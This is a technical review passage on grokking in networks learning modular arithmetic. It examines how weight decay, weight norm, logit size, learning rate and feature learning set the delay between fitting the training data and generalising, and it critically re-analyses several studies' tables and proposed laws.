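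Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, studied networks with standard hidden units that fit a randomly chosen fraction of the addition table with a margin of at least 1. They proved that, for any fixed fraction, even the least accurate of the networks with the smallest possible ordinary weight norm approaches 100% accuracy on the held-out cells as the modulus grows. The theorem assumes a very wide network, with as many hidden units as there are cells, and does not show that training finds a solution with the smallest norm.

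The proof uses a network built from waves to bound the weight norm. This network can compute the whole table with small weights, using a number of frequencies roughly proportional to the logarithm of the modulus, so the solution with the smallest norm cannot exceed that network's norm. Networks within this bound can produce too few patterns of error for any of them to fit a random set of training cells and still be wrong on a substantial share of the table.

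Small weights help a network generalise only if the table has a rule. Gu and colleagues also proved that no learning method can generalise from part of a typical random Latin square, a table in which every symbol appears once in each row and column. In their experiments with 97 symbols, all 30 networks trained on disguised addition tables generalised, while all 24 trained on random Latin squares scored below 0.14% on held-out cells.

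### The gap without weight decay

Varma and colleagues call their reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation, since networks can also grok without it. They suggest, but did not test, that gradient descent may itself favour efficient solutions, and that the speed of the change depends on both this effect and weight decay. This would explain why grokking slows as decay weakens but does not always disappear.

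This has a theoretical basis. Mohamadi and colleagues cite a proof that, in networks like theirs, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss tends towards a large margin relative to the norm even without a penalty, though the norm itself grows without limit. The proof guarantees only that training approaches a point satisfying the conditions for a maximum, which need not be the best solution overall.

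Singh and colleagues object that shrinking weights are not essential for generalisation. They trained a network on 20% of the table modulo 107 by having it imitate the output probabilities of a teacher network that had already generalised modulo 113. The student generalised without weight decay while its norm rose. But efficiency depends on how large the logits are for a given norm, so it can improve even as the norm rises. The teacher's probabilities also carry information that ordinary training answers lack, so the result does not disprove a critical size for ordinary training.

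*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that a network generalised and then, after about ten million steps without weight decay, stopped generalising on the same data. This is harder for the theory to explain. The data did not change, so a smaller dataset cannot explain the collapse, and if gradient descent favours efficient solutions by itself, it should have kept the generalising one.

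## Changing the weight norm directly

Varma and colleagues explained which solution weight decay favours, but not how long a network takes to reach it. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) had already proposed in *Omnigrok* that a network generalises once its weight norm has fallen to a suitable size, and that the delay is the time weight decay takes to bring it there. They tested this by setting the norm directly, and later researchers have extended and challenged the experiment.

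### An L and a U

*Omnigrok* separates the size of the weights from their direction, meaning their values relative to one another. The network was trained as usual, but after every step all the weights were rescaled by a common factor to restore a chosen norm w, so training could change only the direction. Repeating this for many values of w produced a curve of training loss against w and another of held-out loss.

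The training loss curve is L-shaped. A network with very small weights cannot fit its data, so the loss starts high and falls as w increases. It then stays near zero, because a network can always have extra weights that don't affect its output. The held-out loss curve is U-shaped. It is high at small norms for the same reason, lowest around some norm w_c, and high again at larger norms, where training finds solutions that fit only the training examples.

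Grokking happens at weight norms above w_c, where the two curves differ. A network with a large norm quickly reaches a nearby memorising solution. The gradient of the loss then almost vanishes, so the weights change mainly through weight decay, which slowly reduces their norm. A network that starts below w_c should generalise quickly, whatever the strength of weight decay.

### How long shrinking takes

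If the loss contributes no gradient, AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step. A network that starts with norm w₀ therefore has, after t steps, the norm

w(t) = w₀(1 − ηλ)ᵗ ≈ w₀ exp(−ηλt)

Setting w(t) equal to w_c and taking logarithms gives the time to generalise:

t = ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηλ)

The *Omnigrok* team left out η when they first stated this formula, but included it in a later derivation.

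They first tested the idea on an artificial task. A "teacher" network with random weights produced 100 training examples and 100 held-out ones, and a "student" of the same design learned to imitate it at η = 0.0003. The held-out loss was lowest near the weight norm of a standard random initialisation. Students that started at half that norm always generalised quickly. Those that started at twice that norm failed to generalise with λ = 0, generalised slowly with λ = 0.03 and much sooner with λ = 1. As λ rose from 0.03 to 1, the time to fit the training data stayed constant and the time to generalise fell in inverse proportion to λ.

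If the norm has to halve, the formula gives about 2,300 steps at λ = 1 and 77,000 at λ = 0.03, assuming that the decay acts separately from the gradient. Both fit within the experiment's 100,000 steps. Without η, the formula would give less than one step at λ = 1.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark then trained Nanda and colleagues' transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. The time to generalise was again inversely proportional to λ over roughly two orders of magnitude. Some random starting points consistently took longer than others, but the relation held for each one. Researchers have since re-examined this relation in sweeps from 2026.

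This is weaker support for the shrinkage formula than it seems, because any process that weight decay drives at a rate of ηλ would give the same inverse relation. The length of the delay tests the formula more strictly. At η = 0.001 and λ = 1, shrinking for 10,000 steps would divide the norm by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

Real norms fall far less. Truong and colleagues, whose norm-separation law rests on the same idea, trained transformers on half the table for addition modulo 97 with those values of η and λ. The squared norm was about 3,900 when the networks had fitted their data and about 300 after they had generalised, so the norm fell by a factor of 3.6. Shrinking alone would take about 1,280 steps to do this. The measured delay averaged 1,000 steps, so the formula is roughly right in this case.

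Shrinkage alone cannot explain much longer delays. Howe used the same η, λ and table, but trained on only 30% of the table, and ordinary networks took a median of 19,950 steps to generalise. The norm would have to fall by a factor of hundreds of millions for shrinkage alone to account for that delay.

The squared weight norm shrinks more slowly than it would under weight decay alone. Truong and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to it and found that it approached its final level at about 1.4ηλ per step. They describe this as faster than weight decay alone, but if every weight shrinks at ηλ, the squared norm shrinks at 2ηλ. The loss gradient presumably makes some of the weights grow back.

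### Drifting along the edge

The *Omnigrok* paper has a second stage that can fill this gap. The team analysed it in the toy network that adds numbers from 0 to 9, and described the embeddings by a single quantity m, which they call messiness. At m = 1 the embeddings are random, at m = 0 they are evenly spaced along a line, and values in between are mixtures of the two. With equal learning rates for the embeddings and the decoder, the decoder's norm w and the messiness change as follows:

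dw/dt = −η(∂ℓ/∂w + λw)

dm/dt = −η ∂ℓ/∂m

Here ℓ is the lowest training loss that a decoder of norm w can reach with embeddings of messiness m.

While w is large, the decoder can fit the training data with messy embeddings as easily as with ordered ones. Both derivatives of ℓ are close to zero, so m barely changes while weight decay shrinks w. Eventually the decoder becomes too small to fit the data with such messy embeddings, and the training loss begins to rise. Its gradient now pushes w up, which counteracts the decay, and pushes m down, so the embeddings slowly become more ordered. This allows the decoder to shrink a little further. The network drifts along the edge of the low-loss region until it reaches the generalising solution.

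On a plot of m against ln w, let the edge rise at an angle θ, and let the whole journey lower ln w by L and m by h. The network first covers a distance of L − h/tan θ at speed ηλ. It then covers h/sin θ along the edge, where only part of the pull of weight decay acts in the direction of travel, so its speed is ηλ cos θ. Adding the two times gives

t = (L + h tan θ) / (ηλ)

The extra term can be large even when the norm barely changes. Suppose the norm falls by a factor of 3.6, as in the measurements above, so that L = 1.28, and the embeddings go from random to perfectly ordered, so that h = 1. A delay of 10,000 steps then requires tan θ ≈ 8.7, which puts the edge at about 83°. The network would shrink for about 1,170 steps and then drift for about 8,830, and the norm would fall by only 11% during the drift.

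The angle in this example is invented to fit the delay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark mapped the edge only for the toy network and call the path a thought experiment. It assumes that the decoder adapts instantly to the current embeddings and that the embeddings move in a straight line from random to ordered.

The account does explain both why the whole delay is proportional to 1/λ, as in the sweep modulo 113, and why it depends on the amount of data. When the team trained the decoder on all 55 pairs, the edge was less steep than with 45, which predicts faster generalisation. With 35 or 25 pairs, the edge did not lead to the ordered solution, so the network should never generalise.

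### Why order needs less weight

*Omnigrok* argues that the edge slopes because a good representation needs a smaller norm than a bad one. When the numbers 0 to 9 have evenly spaced embeddings, the decoder receives only 19 different inputs, one for each possible sum, whereas random embeddings give it 55, one for each pair. For p symbols, the number of inputs grows in proportion to p with evenly spaced embeddings and to p² with random ones. This fits later measurements by Varma and colleagues, in which memorising more cells required larger weights.

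A starting norm that suits random embeddings is therefore too large once the embeddings are ordered. The team use this to explain why grokking occurs in arithmetic with ordinary starting weights, while they had to enlarge the starting weights to produce it with images and text.

On this account, small weights and ordered embeddings are compatible explanations for grokking. Weight decay leaves the decoder unable to fit the training data from disordered embeddings, and the resulting rise in training loss causes the embeddings to become ordered.

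### Holding the norm at one value

If the delay comes from too large a norm, a network held at a small norm should have little or no delay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark started their modulo 113 transformer at 0.8 times its usual norm and kept it there by rescaling the weights after every step. Accuracy on the training and held-out cells rose almost together. In an ordinary run, the norm rose while the network memorised, then fell below its starting value as the network generalised.

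The team show accuracy curves for only this norm, so we cannot tell from the experiment how the delay varies with the norm. Howe has since found that transformers held at a fixed norm generalised a median of 8.6 times as fast as ordinary ones, and that lower norms gave larger speed-ups.

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) measured the relation by training a simple network on 40% of the table for addition modulo 59, with λ = 1. When they did not change the norm directly, the network reached 90% held-out accuracy once its norm had fallen to about 55. This value varied by only 1–2% as they changed the training share from 30% to 65% of the table, so it looked like a threshold that the norm must cross.

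The team then held the norm at various multiples of this natural value, starting after the network had fitted its data. The table gives the median number of steps the network took to generalise, over 16 runs at each setting.

| Norm held at | η = 0.001 | η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 × natural value | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 × | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 × | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 × | 27,925 | 16,893 |

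Networks generalised at every one of these norms, so there is no threshold in this range. Up to about 1.25 times the natural value, the time to generalise grew exponentially with the norm, roughly doubling with each 10% increase, at a similar rate for moduli from 41 to 71. At modulus 31, networks held at 0.85 times the natural norm failed to generalise, possibly because such small weights could not easily form the solution.

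At η = 0.001, none of the networks held at 1.30 times the natural norm generalised within 20,000 steps, but most did by step 30,000, and all did in a repeat with a much longer limit. A 20,000-step limit had earlier misled the team into concluding that a high norm prevents grokking.

### What the clamp controls for

The rescaling alone does not cause the delay, since networks held at exactly their natural norm took about as long to grok as networks trained without rescaling.

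The network also has to be held at the new norm. When Truong, Doan and colleagues rescaled the weights once, to between 0.7 and 1.3 times the natural norm, and then let training continue, the time to generalise changed by a factor of at most 1.2. A low starting norm did not help either, because the norm climbed back. The *Omnigrok* transformer therefore probably benefited from being held at a low norm throughout training, not from starting there.

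The team accept that holding the norm low may just be another way of applying strong weight decay, since networks held at low norms behaved like networks trained with larger λ. But they argue that no setting of λ can reproduce the long delays at high norms. This claim is too strong, because their comparison covered only λ = 1 and above. Elsewhere in the paper they report that networks trained with λ = 0.3 generalised at a norm of about 63, which is the norm of the 1.15 clamp, so weaker decay can evidently reach at least part of the high-norm range.

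Unused weights can still shrink when the norm is fixed. If the loss makes some weights grow, rescaling the whole network to its old norm shrinks all the others, which is a form of decay.

### Large weights or large logits

Scaling up all the weights also enlarges the logits, so holding the norm fixed might delay generalisation only through its effect on the logits. Clamping alone cannot separate the effect of the norm from that of the logits. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026) separates them by dividing the logits by a fixed number τ, called a temperature, before computing the loss. Because τ is not a weight, raising it reduces the logits without changing the norm.

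The table shows results for addition modulo 59. Logit size here is the square root of the sum of the squared logits after division by τ, averaged over all cells at the time of generalisation.

| Norm held at | τ | Logit size | Steps to generalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| natural value | 1 | 23.9 | 3,675 |
| 1.15 × | 1 | 34.3 | 12,600 |
| 1.15 × | 1.3 | 26.5 | 6,825 |
| 1.15 × | 1.7 | 20.9 | 3,450 |

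With τ = 1.7, the network generalised slightly sooner than at its natural norm, although its weights were 15% larger. Truong estimated that bringing the logits back to their original size removed 83% of the added time modulo 59 and 89% modulo 97. The time to fit stayed between 175 and 250 steps in all these runs, so the temperature was not just speeding up training overall.

The proposed mechanism is saturation. When the logits are large, the network gives the correct training answers probabilities very close to 1, so the cross-entropy loss produces only small gradients. It is not fully clear how this slows generalisation, since Adam cancels any uniform change in gradient size.

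Truong also trained networks with a different loss, the squared difference between each logit and a fixed target, which kept the logits at nearly the same size whatever the temperature. Raising the norm by 15% still increased the time to generalise by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9, compared with 3.4 under cross-entropy. The norm must therefore also affect the time to generalise in some way other than by changing the size of the logits, but the experiment does not identify how.

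A further experiment measured how much the shrinking itself contributes. Truong trained each network normally for 800 steps, by which time it had fitted its data, then continued from that state in four ways. These are the median further steps to generalise modulo 59:

| Norm after step 800 | Further steps |
|---|---|
| held 13% lower | 1,525 |
| free to shrink | 4,225 |
| held at its current value | 7,200 |
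| held 15% higher | 24,162 |

The network generalised even when its norm was held at its current value, so further shrinking is not necessary. But it helps, since the network needed only about 60% as many steps when its norm was left free, and only about 30% as many in the modulo 97 case.

The longest generalisation times measured in these experiments may be underestimates. Truong repeated a run at 1.25 times the natural norm with more precise arithmetic. The original network generalised after about 25,400 steps, but the repeat had not generalised by step 60,000. With such large logits, rounding errors can change the outcome, and they might also explain why the times at 1.30 fell below the exponential curve.

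### When layer normalisation breaks the link

Many transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors inside the network to a standard size. Doubling all the weights just before this step has almost no effect on the output, so the total weight norm is a poor indicator of the size of the logits.

Truong, Doan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with and without layer normalisation. Without it, the norm had an even stronger effect than in the simple network. The median time to generalise rose from 718 steps at 0.85 times the natural norm to 6,608 at the natural norm and 73,966 at 1.15 times. With layer normalisation, the total norm at generalisation varied by about 15% as the team changed the amount of data. Only the last matrix, which still sets the size of the logits, had a fairly constant norm. Holding that matrix at a higher norm delayed generalisation by at most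 a factor of about two, and doing the same to earlier weights had a similar effect.

The strong results on the weight norm therefore apply to networks without layer normalisation. Howe left it out deliberately for this reason.

Researchers can also fix the size of the internal vectors completely. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, rescaled the vector inside a one-layer transformer to length 1 after every operation. They combined this with three other changes: giving each row of the last matrix length 1, multiplying the logits by 10, and switching weight decay on or off. They trained ten networks on addition modulo 113 for each of the 16 combinations, with up to 50,000 steps. With λ = 1, the mean times among the networks that generalised were:

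| Change to the output | Internal vectors free | Internal vectors of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 44,100 (2 of 10 runs) | 4,500 |
| logits × 10 | 21,900 | 2,760 |
| rows of length 1 | 24,680 | 660 |
| both | 9,420 | 820 |

Without weight decay, networks generalised only when both the internal vectors and the rows of the last matrix had length 1. Nineteen of 20 such networks generalised, typically after about 1,000 steps. These were also the only networks whose logits could not grow without limit, which fits Truong's explanation. Hampton and colleagues caution that their design cannot separate the effect of the internal vectors' shape from that of the output's size.

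They also varied the multiplier directly in networks with weight decay and both lengths fixed. The mean time stayed between 580 and 820 steps for multipliers from 1 to 10, then rose to 5,480 at 50 and 7,422 at 100. Networks with very large logits again generalised late. This does not necessarily conflict with the left-hand column of the table, where multiplying the logits by 10 made the networks faster. The weights and internal vectors of those networks were free to shrink in response, so we can't infer the size of their logits from the multiplier.

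### Networks with the same norm and fewer connections

Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, question whether the norm is enough to explain the delay. Their method comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large random network contains a small subnetwork that learns well by itself. They trained a network on addition modulo 67 until it generalised, deleted the smallest 60% of its weights, and reset the rest to their original random values. When they trained this "grokked ticket", it generalised almost as soon as it fitted its training data.

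Deleting weights lowers the norm, so the team built comparison networks that kept all their connections but started with smaller weights, giving them the same total norm as the ticket. These generalised much later than the ticket, and the result was the same in a transformer. The team also removed the same number of weights using four methods that do not use a trained network, including random deletion. None of these networks generalised faster than the full one. Minegishi and colleagues concluded that the ticket's advantage comes from which connections it keeps, and that weight decay helps mainly by finding them.

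The comparison matched the norm only at the start of training. The later clamp experiments showed that a low starting norm has little effect unless something keeps it low, so these networks were not a strong test of the norm. In the team's graphs, the ordinary weight norms of all the networks fell as accuracy rose and ended at similar values. The ticket also carries information from a network that has already generalised. Its surviving connections form a periodic pattern, like the waves in the finished solution, and tickets taken before the network had generalised did not generalise fully.

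The result does show that two networks with the same starting norm can have very different delays. In another experiment, Minegishi and colleagues took a network that had memorised its data and trained only which weights to delete, leaving the values of the others unchanged. Held-out accuracy reached 92% after 2,000 epochs, compared with 100% for ordinary training with weight decay from the same state. The experiment does not rule out a role for the norm, because ordinary training did better and deleting weights also lowers the norm.

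*Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports an experiment that separates weight norm from direction more directly, by giving networks one or the other from a different training run. Transferring the norm had only a modest effect on the delay. The direction, but not the norm, carried information about which solution the donor was forming, and whether the recipient adopted that solution depended on the recipient's own norm.

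## Sweeping the strength of weight decay

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark found in *Omnigrok* that the time to generalise was inversely proportional to the weight decay strength, λ, and Nanda and colleagues' results at three settings roughly agreed. Larger sweeps from 2026 show that this rule holds only over a limited range. With weaker decay, networks do not generalise before training ends, and with stronger decay they cannot fit their training data.

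### Eight strengths of decay

Truong and colleagues ran the clearest sweep in their work on the norm-separation law. They trained a one-layer transformer on half of the table for addition modulo 97, using AdamW with η = 0.001 and batches of 512 cells. They tried eight values of λ, with ten random starting points for each.

| λ | Runs that generalised | Mean steps to generalise | Squared norm when fitted | Squared norm late in training |
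|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,808 | 15,060 |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,686 | 11,877 |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 6,225 | 568 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – | – | 232 |

Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, every run generalised, and stronger decay always made it happen sooner. The team fitted a straight line to the time to generalise against 1/λ and found a slope of 1,182 steps. With an intercept of about 890 steps, this line comes within about 100 steps of all four means:

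time to generalise ≈ 890 + 1,182/λ

The same line suggests that the two weakest settings failed because their runs were too short. It predicts about 119,000 steps for λ = 0.01 and nearly 1.2 million for λ = 0.001, but those runs lasted only 15,000 steps. Truong and colleagues conclude that such weak decay leaves no gap in norm to drive the change. However, the squared norm at λ = 0.01 had already fallen by about a fifth, and weight decay alone would have cut it by only 26% in that time. These networks were probably still progressing toward the change when training stopped.

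At the strong end of the sweep, the change is abrupt. Doubling λ from 1 to 2 made seven of the ten runs fail and multiplied the mean time of the other three by about 20. At λ = 5 no network generalised, and the team report no norm at fitting. They explain that decay this strong keeps the network from reaching a memorising solution with large weights.

That explanation is incomplete, because a network that skips memorisation could in principle generalise at once. The more basic problem seems to be that strong decay prevents any kind of fitting. Under AdamW, a steadily pushed weight settles at a size of about 1/λ, which is only 0.2 at λ = 5. The networks at λ = 5 ended with a squared norm of 232, below the 266 of the networks that generalised at λ = 1, so small weights were not enough for generalisation.

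The useful range also shifts between set-ups. Nanda and colleagues' transformer still grokked at λ = 3, and at modulus 53 it needed λ = 5. They used the same optimiser and learning rate as Truong and colleagues, but trained on their whole training set at each step, and that set covered a smaller share of the table.

### Why ten times the decay gave six times the speed

Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 cut the mean time to generalise from 12,700 steps to 2,100, a factor of six. An inverse law predicts a factor of ten. Truong and colleagues say that changes in the norm fully explain the difference. In their law, the delay is proportional to

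ln(V_fit / V_gen) / (ηλ)

where V_fit is the squared norm when the network has fitted its data and V_gen is the squared norm after it has generalised.

Their table does not support this. The logarithm rises from 1.94 at λ = 0.1 to 2.28 at λ = 1, so the law predicts a speed-up of 10 × 1.94/2.28 ≈ 8.5. The correction therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

The law is also meant to describe the delay between fitting and generalising, whereas the sixfold figure is for the total time from the start of training. Truong and colleagues report the delay only after adjusting it for λ and the norm ratio, but undoing the adjustment gives approximate values for both parts of the total time.

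| λ | Time to fit | Delay | Delay × λ | Adjusted for norm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 600 | 12,100 | 1,210 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 700 | 4,200 | 1,260 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 2,150 | 1,070 | 447 |
| 1 | 1,100 | 990 | 990 | 434 |

The delay fell by a factor of about 12, slightly more than an inverse law predicts. The total time fell by a factor of only six because the time to fit nearly doubled. If the law were exact, the last column would be constant, but it varies more than the column before it. Correcting for the norm ratio therefore worsens the prediction of the delay in this sweep.

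These figures also show why strengthening weight decay eventually stops helping. Fitting takes about 5% of the total time at λ = 0.1, so almost any cut in the delay is worthwhile, but it takes more than half at λ = 1. Even if stronger decay removed the delay entirely, the network would still need over 1,000 steps to fit, and that number would keep rising with decay.

The norm ratio also poorly explains the difference in delay between multiplication and addition. Truong and colleagues found an average delay of 3,320 steps for multiplication modulo 97 and 950 for addition. They attribute the difference to a larger norm ratio, but the logarithm of the ratio was only about 1.2 times as large for multiplication, while the delay was 3.5 times as long. They suggest that multiplication tables are richer and harder to memorise. But apart from its zeros, the multiplication table is an addition table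 with the symbols renamed, so some unreported difference in the set-up may be responsible.

The correction works better across moduli. As the modulus rose from 53 to 127, the measured delay fell from 2,086 steps to 585, and delays across 49 runs correlated at 0.91 with the law's predictions. Even here, the predicted delay fell by a factor of only 1.7, while the measured delay fell by a factor of 3.6.

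### Predicting the delay from one setting

The same team revised the law two months later. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, use the correct rate of 2ηλ per step for pure shrinkage of the squared norm. The new law is

delay ≈ ln(V_fit / V*) / (2κηλ)

Here V* is the squared norm at which held-out accuracy rises, and κ corrects for the difference between AdamW and pure shrinkage. The team estimate both from experiments.

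In one-layer transformers, the median κ was 0.24, so the norm shrank about four times more slowly than under pure decay. The first version of the law put the rate at 1.4ηλ, about three times faster than this median implies. The estimates differ partly because the team changed its fitting method. It first fitted a curve that levels off at a final norm, and later fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the norm, which gives a lower rate because the norm flattens out towards the end.

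Truong and colleagues estimated κ and V* at one combination of η and λ, then predicted the delay in 26 runs at other combinations. The average error was 17.7%, over delays that spanned a 41-fold range. This is about as accurate as a prediction can be, since the delay varied by about 20% between runs that differed only in their random starting point. The average error was 23.3% across different moduli, and 67% at modulus 53.

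Most of this success probably comes from the factor 1/(ηλ). The team found that V* stayed at a fairly constant fraction of V_fit within each type of network. If that fraction is constant, the logarithm is too, and the law reduces to a constant divided by ηλ. When the team compared single measurements across runs, the logarithm of the norm ratio explained only 8% of the variation.

The same comparison gave an exponent of 1.26 ± 0.21 for λ and 1.02 ± 0.08 for η, where an inverse law requires 1 for both. With an exponent of 1.26, ten times the decay would shorten the delay by a factor of 18. The uncertainty is large, but an exponent above 1 agrees with the twelvefold drop in the first sweep.

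The revised theory adds a second condition, that the weights must turn far enough from the direction they had when the network fitted its data, by about 47° in the team's main setting. In three runs, the team froze the norm as soon as the network had fitted its data. The weights turned by only about 13°, and none of the networks generalised within 30,000 steps. This limit may have been too short, because in Truong's later experiment on a simpler network, holding the norm at its current value slowed generalisation without preventing it.

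### The learning rate

If the product ηλ determines the speed of grokking, halving the learning rate η should double the time to generalise, just as halving λ does. Truong and colleagues tested this at λ = 1 with five runs for each learning rate.

| η | Mean steps to generalise | Steps × η |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 840 | 1.7 |
| 0.001 | 1,760 | 1.8 |
| 0.0005 | 5,280 | 2.6 |
| 0.0002 | 35,680 | 7.1 |
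| 0.0001 | 100,350 (4 of 5 runs) | 10.0 |

Under the inverse law, the last column should be constant, but it rises sixfold. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 20 multiplied the time by about 120. The team say the result confirms the law because a straight line against 1/η explains 92% of the variation. That line has an intercept of about −10,700 steps, so at η = 0.002 it predicts that the network generalises more than 5,000 steps before training begins. The two slowest settings dominate the fit, which obscures how poorly the line fits the others.

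The later exponent of 1.02 for η came from networks whose gradients were computed on the whole training set, whereas this sweep used batches of 512. Smaller learning rates reduce the noise that batches add to the weights, and Power and colleagues had found that noise helps. Low learning rates may therefore have reduced this benefit as well as slowing the decay, though neither study tests this.

### Directions that only weight decay moves

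Kim used a model that can be solved exactly to show where the factor 1/(ηλ) comes from. The model's output is a weighted sum of fixed features, with more weights than there are training examples. Many changes to the weights therefore leave every training prediction the same.

In Kim's test case, the model has 60 weights and eight training examples, and its inputs have 20 dimensions. The 60 possible directions of movement fall into three groups:

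- Eight directions change the training predictions.
- Twelve directions change predictions on other inputs but leave the training predictions alone.
- Forty directions change no prediction at all.

Training quickly sets the weights along the first eight directions. Along the next twelve, the loss gradient is always zero, so the random starting values remain and worsen predictions on new inputs. Only weight decay removes them, so the model fits the training data early but generalises late, even though its features never change.

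The speed depends on how the optimiser applies the decay. Let q be the size of the weights along one of the twelve directions. Under an L2 penalty with momentum β, each step computes

v ← βv − ηλq

q ← q + v

Each push towards zero continues in later steps at strength β, β² and so on. The total effect is 1 + β + β² + …, which equals 1/(1 − β). When decay is weak, q therefore shrinks by a fraction of about ηλ/(1 − β) per step, and the number of steps it takes to fall from q₀ to a small value ε is

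n ≈ ((1 − β)/(ηλ)) · ln(q₀/ε)

Decoupled weight decay bypasses the momentum, so q shrinks by only ηλ per step and the factor (1 − β) disappears. With η = 0.05, λ = 0.002 and β = 0.95, an idle weight halves in about 330 steps under the L2 penalty and about 6,930 under decoupled decay. Kim's simulations matched both rates, but they check the algebra of the linear model and provide little evidence about real networks.

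For a more realistic test, Kim trained a two-layer network on 158 of the 289 cells in the addition table modulo 17. The weights started at five times their usual size, and training used momentum with an L2 penalty. In the main run, the network fitted its training data after about 400 steps and passed 90% held-out accuracy after about 10,500. Kim then tried 27 combinations of η, λ and β. Among the runs that reached 90%, the time taken to do so was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), with a fitted exponent of 1.01.

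All 27 runs used the same starting point and the same training cells, so they do not show how much chance affects the result. They also all used an L2 penalty, so the predicted difference between coupled and decoupled decay remains untested in a network that groks. The theory does not cover Adam or AdamW.

The held-out loss approached its final level at a rate within 25% of the linear model's prediction, but the weights along the directions Kim had identified at step 2,000 shrank several times more slowly than it predicted. Kim concludes that these directions were turning as the network changed its features.

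### What the proofs assume

Other proofs reach a similar time scale under different assumptions. According to Pracher and colleagues, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that both the early fit and the late improvement on new data occur in ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty. Their proof assumes more weights than training examples and training by gradient descent. It also bounds the delay in terms of the learning rate, the weight decay, the amount of data, the number of features and the starting weights.

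Boursier and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, allows the features to change but requires very weak decay and infinitesimally small training steps. Once the weights reach the set of solutions with flat loss, they follow

dθ/dt = −λPθ

Here P keeps only the part of the movement that stays on the set. Measuring time in units of 1/λ removes λ from the equation, so λ sets the speed but not the path. The theorem explains the pace and the fall in norm, but a separate argument is needed to show that solutions with a smaller norm generalise better.

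Truong and colleagues also offer a proof of their first law. They assume that the loss gradient vanishes at memorising solutions, so the norm shrinks at a known rate, and that the network generalises once its norm reaches a particular value. They then bound the time the norm takes to reach that value, but they only assume its link to generalisation, which is the harder part. The later paper treats that link as something to establish by experiment.

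### From lazy to rich training

Mohamadi and colleagues' result on lazy training suggests that fixed features cannot explain how a network learns modular addition from a small share of the table, although they can explain a delay. The network has to move into rich training, in which it rebuilds its features, and a theory of weight decay should explain how decay causes this move.

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues, 2024) proved that training with weight decay can have two phases. Pracher and colleagues describe these as an early phase, in which the network behaves like a kernel method with fixed features, and a late phase, in which training favours different solutions. The proof applies to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Biases, layer normalisation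 and standard attention usually break this property.

Pracher and colleagues propose a mechanism for the move from one phase to the other. They study homogeneous networks trained with squared loss and an L2 penalty. Their theory splits the network's outputs into patterns, which for modular addition are waves, and gives each pattern a strength Λ. The strength measures how readily the current features let training change the output in that pattern. In a two-layer network with fixed features, weight decay prevents a perfect fit and leaves an error equal to a fraction

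2λ′/(Λ + 2λ′)

of each pattern in the correct answers. Here λ′ is λ rescaled to match the way the loss is averaged.

Suppose λ′ = 0.1. A pattern with strength 10 has a remaining error of 2%, while one with strength 0.2 has a remaining error of 50%. Training accuracy can still be 100% despite these errors. Weight decay leaves the largest relative errors in the patterns that the features represent worst.

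These errors keep producing gradients, which can strengthen the neglected patterns. For a single pattern of size y, Pracher and colleagues derive

dΛ/dt = 2λ′ · (ay/(Λ + 2λ′) − Λ)

where a measures how strongly the remaining error changes the features. The first term in the brackets is growth driven by the error, and the second is shrinkage by weight decay. Both are multiplied by λ′. When decay is weak, its strength therefore sets the speed of the change and has little effect on where it ends, so the time to generalise is proportional to 1/(ηλ).

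Strong decay lowers the end point too. The pattern stops growing at

Λ* = −λ′ + √(λ′² + ay)

Suppose ay = 1 and the network generalises once Λ reaches 0.5. With λ′ = 0.1, Λ would eventually reach 0.90, so the network generalises. With λ′ = 1, Λ stops at 0.41 and the network never generalises. The critical value is λ′ = 0.75, where Λ approaches 0.5 ever more slowly and never passes it.

The equation for Λ requires stronger assumptions than the formula for the remaining error. It treats one wave as independent of the others and assumes that a is positive and roughly constant. The team did not prove that a is positive, but they observed the features changing as predicted. In a network learning addition modulo 97, wave patterns continued to sharpen between steps 3,000 and 20,000, long after training accuracy had levelled off.

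They also tested whether having stronger patterns early in training makes networks generalise sooner. They trained 40 pairs of networks, each pair with the same starting weights and data. For the first 3,000 of 30,000 steps, one network in each pair had an extra objective that pulled its features towards those of a trained network. These networks reached 50% held-out accuracy after an average of 13,500 steps, compared with 20,200 for their partners. This supports the idea that the state of the features controls the delay, although the extra objective may also have changed other things.

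### A grid of 7,560 networks

The theory predicts where each outcome occurs as η and λ vary. Pracher and colleagues tested it on the grid mentioned earlier, with 84 learning rates from 0.1 to 100 and 90 values of λ from 0.000005 to 0.002. At each point they trained one two-layer network, always from the same starting weights. Each network trained on 368 of the 529 cells in the addition table modulo 23, using plain gradient descent for 24,000 steps.

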